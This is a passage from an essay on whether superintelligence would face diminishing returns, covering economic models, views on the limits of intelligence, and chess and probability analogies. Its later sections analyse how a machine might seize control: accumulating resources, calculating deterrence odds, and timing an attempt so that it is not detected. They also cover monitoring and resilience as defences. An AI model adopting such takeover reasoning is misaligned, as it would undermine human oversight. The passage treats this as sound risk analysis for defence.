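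Amodei rejected the view that intelligence would add little as firmly as he rejected the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days. He argued that a machine could, over time, find ways round many of the limits, for instance by designing a better instrument or an experiment that needs no live animals. He gave CRISPR as an example of wasted time. Scientists had known about this bacterial defence system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thought a larger number of very talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

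In an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubted that anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks would hold, because machines might put far more intellectual work into removing them than civilisation has ever put into any subject. Unlike the other limits, the fourth holds back only machines that respect it. Amodei wrote that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, and that an AI without good values brings back the question of risk.

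Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, put the idea of a missing partner into an equation. They divide the economy into physical work, which changes the world, and intelligence, which makes the changes useful. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on P. The parameter ρ, which is below 1, measures how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. If ρ is positive, the two are substitutes, and enough intelligence can make up for a lack of physical work. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and production requires both.

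With complements, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, so output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ) × P. The table illustrates this with P fixed at 1 and τ at one half.

| Intelligence (I) | Output if ρ = −1 (complements) | Output if ρ = 0.5 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | No ceiling |

A thousandfold increase in intelligence slightly less than doubles output in one case and multiplies it by 266 in the other. The result depends on ρ, which Kording and Marinescu did not measure directly. For their main scenario, they used an existing estimate of how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines. They also cite indirect evidence, including a finding that cognitive ability declines slightly with earnings among the highest earners. That evidence has the same weakness as the Swedish scores,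 because it covers only differences between people.

The ceiling also rises with P. A machine that designed better robots and factories could keep raising the ceiling, but only as fast as somebody could build them.

Even when output has a low ceiling, greater intelligence can give a large advantage over rivals. Two companies might be equal except in intelligence, with one at the first row of the table and the other near the last. In the case of complements, the second would make almost twice as much, which could be enough to drive the first out of business. But the need for physical resources gives people some protection. In the same equation, if P is zero and ρ is negative, output is zero however large I is. A machine with no physical resources would first have to buy, borrow or steal them, or persuade people to act for it.

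Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society but expect human and organisational change to set the pace. For new medicines, they note, the slow part is clinical trials, which take years. They then ask whether regulators could speed up trials, for example by replacing some of them with computer simulations. Their argument concerns how quickly society will adopt and benefit from AI. It is less reassuring about a machine with harmful goals, which would not wait for approval.

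### Whether people are already near the limit

Chollet, whose 2017 essay argued against an intelligence explosion, made a different case for diminishing returns in March 2026. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. This ratio has a best possible value, so he compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. He agreed that machines would also have greater speed and better memory, but thought people could get most of these benefits from external tools.

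In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell replied that a notebook stores information without letting anyone think about more of it at once. A person can write down 500 variables but can consider only about seven together. Five hundred variables form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three, so a pattern that involves many of them would be very hard to find by hand. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among thousands of their parts.

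AlphaFold shows that human minds are far from the limit on some problems. It fits Chollet's view equally well, since people built it and use it as a tool. The two views differ mainly on whether people can keep up by using tools whose reasoning they can't follow.

We also have little reason to trust a person's judgment that human intelligence is near the top of what is possible. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player ranks himself in the top tier, although most of the town would name someone else as its champion. A player who has never faced much stronger opponents has no good way to tell how much stronger a player could be.

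The economics writer Noah Smith argued in the newsletter Noahpinion that AI could have enormous effects even if Chollet is right, because a computer can combine ordinary human intelligence with abilities that people lack, such as handling vast amounts of data. A year earlier, Smith had himself suggested that AI might never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing where to have lunch.

AI could collect knowledge that nobody can write down. Smith wrote that no one fully knows how the German company Zeiss makes its extremely smooth mirrors, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. AI could use sensors to record the work of a whole factory and quickly test small improvements.

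Smith also proposed that some parts of the world follow "cloud laws", which are regular enough to use but too complex for a person to grasp or explain. His example is language. Linguists failed for decades to find simple rules behind it, and then AI systems learned to use it fluently, though no one fully understands how. He suggested that economics, politics and turbulent air might have similar laws.

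AI weather forecasting gives some support to this idea, because those models learned useful patterns that no programmer wrote down. But language and weather are unusually favourable cases because they provide huge amounts of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, where data on teenagers' lives were much scarcer, complex models barely beat a simple one. If there are cloud laws of politics, a machine might need data from many more elections than have ever taken place to learn them.

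### Copies and speed

A machine could also outperform people by having many more ideas, even if none were better than theirs. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined ten trillion people thinking at a hundred times human speed. In one year, they would do a quadrillion person-years of thinking, about 125,000 times as much as the world's eight billion people. Byrnes also imagined them with trillions of remote-controlled robot bodies, which would relieve the shortage of physical work in Kording and Marinescu's model.

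Amodei's version is much smaller, with millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even one million copies at the lowest speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms thousands of experts working together for years. It adds that the fundamental limits on AI may be well beyond the practical limits of actual systems.

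Running many copies helps most when the work divides into separate parts. A million copies could search a million computer programs for weaknesses, but they might all overlook the same kind of weakness. Speed helps even when each step depends on the last. At a hundred times human speed, a machine has about four days of thinking time for every hour that passes, and nearly two years for every week that a committee takes to reply. But it would spend much of that time waiting if its next step depended on the committee's answer.

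History may lead us to underestimate the value of such an advantage. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that intelligent people rarely gain unlimited power over others because people of similar intelligence stop them. Evidence about clever executives and politicians comes from contests between near equals, so it is little help in predicting a contest in which one side is far ahead of everyone else. It would become relevant again if several machines of similar ability held one another back.

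### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, use chess to explain why people could expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that an ordinary player facing Stockfish, as with Deep Blue, can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. They argue that a smarter AI would likewise be harder to predict step by step but more likely to reach its goal.

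The chess analogy is right that a planner can make mistakes and still win almost every game against people, as Stockfish does. It is also right that people's failure to think of a winning plan is weak evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but no player can see all the consequences. A surprising move by a stronger player therefore often reveals a fact about the position that the weaker player had missed.

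The analogy is weaker as evidence about who would win a real conflict. People are confident in Stockfish because it has won a huge number of games, and no such record exists for a machine against humanity. Chess players also start with equal armies, see the whole board and know all the rules, whereas a superintelligence would probably start with no army and run on computers that people own and can switch off. People could study copies of it in advance or call on other AI systems for help, neither of which chess allows.

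A superintelligence's advantage would also depend on the game. AI Impacts compared chess with tic-tac-toe, in which a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful adult. Neither could predict a long series of bounces in pinball, which is at the other extreme. Stockfish dominates people because chess lies between these extremes and leaves a lot of room to play better than humans do. Breaking into computer systems probably resembles chess in this respect, while predicting a crowd's reaction to a rumour may be closer to pinball. A machine that could choose how to compete would choose the areas with the most room to outperform humans.

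### A slight edge, repeated

Even where there is little room for improvement, a small advantage can add up. Suppose a machine and its rivals compete over many decisions with equal stakes, and the machine has a 52% chance of winning each one. The table shows its chance of winning more than half of them.

| Number of decisions | Chance that the machine is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 66% |
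| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% |

Observers might see no sign of superior foresight in a machine that loses to humans on 48% of decisions and wins the rest. Its expected lead still grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so after enough decisions luck hardly matters.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If the 10,001 decisions followed from 101 judgments, each determining about 99 decisions, the machine's chance of being ahead would be about 66%, as in the second row. Copies of one system might well make the same judgments.

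Rivals can also shrink the edge by using AI tools. If these cut the machine's chance of winning each decision from 52% to 50.2%, its chance of being ahead after 10,001 decisions falls to about 66%. An edge one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many decisions to have the same effect. This supports Barak and Edelman's case, because people with good AI advisers would not need to match the machine exactly to stay in the contest for a long time.

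Repetition can also work against the machine. Some mistakes end the contest, for example by leading people to shut the machine down, and even a tiny risk of such a mistake adds up over thousands of decisions. The machine would therefore do best where its gains accumulate and its failures look harmless.

### What limited foresight means for catastrophic risk

A machine trying to take control from people would not need a flawless plan. It could build up money, computing power and allies through many small successes, correcting mistakes along the way. The limits on prediction don't rule this out, but they make it unlikely that the machine could be certain of success at the start.

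Uncertainty about the outcome might deter a superintelligence from harmful acts. Barak and Edelman list deterrence, along with prevention and giving AI good values, among the ways to stop such acts, and think AI safety research has concentrated too much on values. But deterrence depends on how much the machine could gain or lose. If it valued success at 100 and expected to lose 10 by failing, it would gain on average from any attempt with more than about a 9% chance of success. A machine that expected people to replace it soon might think it had even less to lose.

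Limited foresight also creates dangers that a perfect planner would not pose. A machine might overestimate its chances and attempt a takeover that could not succeed, doing great damage before people stopped it. A machine with no harmful goals could also cause a disaster by mistake, particularly if people had put it in charge of something vital, such as a power grid or the design of new viruses for medical research.

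Fallibility offers some hope because failed takeover attempts can warn people. The value of a warning depends on how likely people are to notice it and whether they can act on it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the machine keeps trying until it succeeds or people detect a failed attempt and stop it for good.

| Chance that people detect a failed attempt | Chance that the machine eventually succeeds |
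|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 6% |

Better detection makes a large difference here, even when the machine's intelligence and plans stay the same. People would not have to do all the monitoring themselves. Barak and Edelman proposed using AI systems with short-term goals to monitor other AIs. They also proposed making important computer systems much harder to break into by using software mathematically proven to be secure.

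Preparation can also limit the harm from attacks and accidents that nobody foresaw. Kapoor and colleagues call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that institutions will need resilience because the social effects of AI are so hard to predict. Its example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecasts about AI technology were remarkably accurate, but whose forecasts about its effects on society mostly got even the direction wrong.

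Resilience and detection help least against a machine that waits for a better chance of success. If it made no attempt until that chance was 50%, and people detected 80% of failures and then stopped it, it would eventually succeed 56% of the time. Most of those successes would come on the first attempt, before there was any failure to detect.
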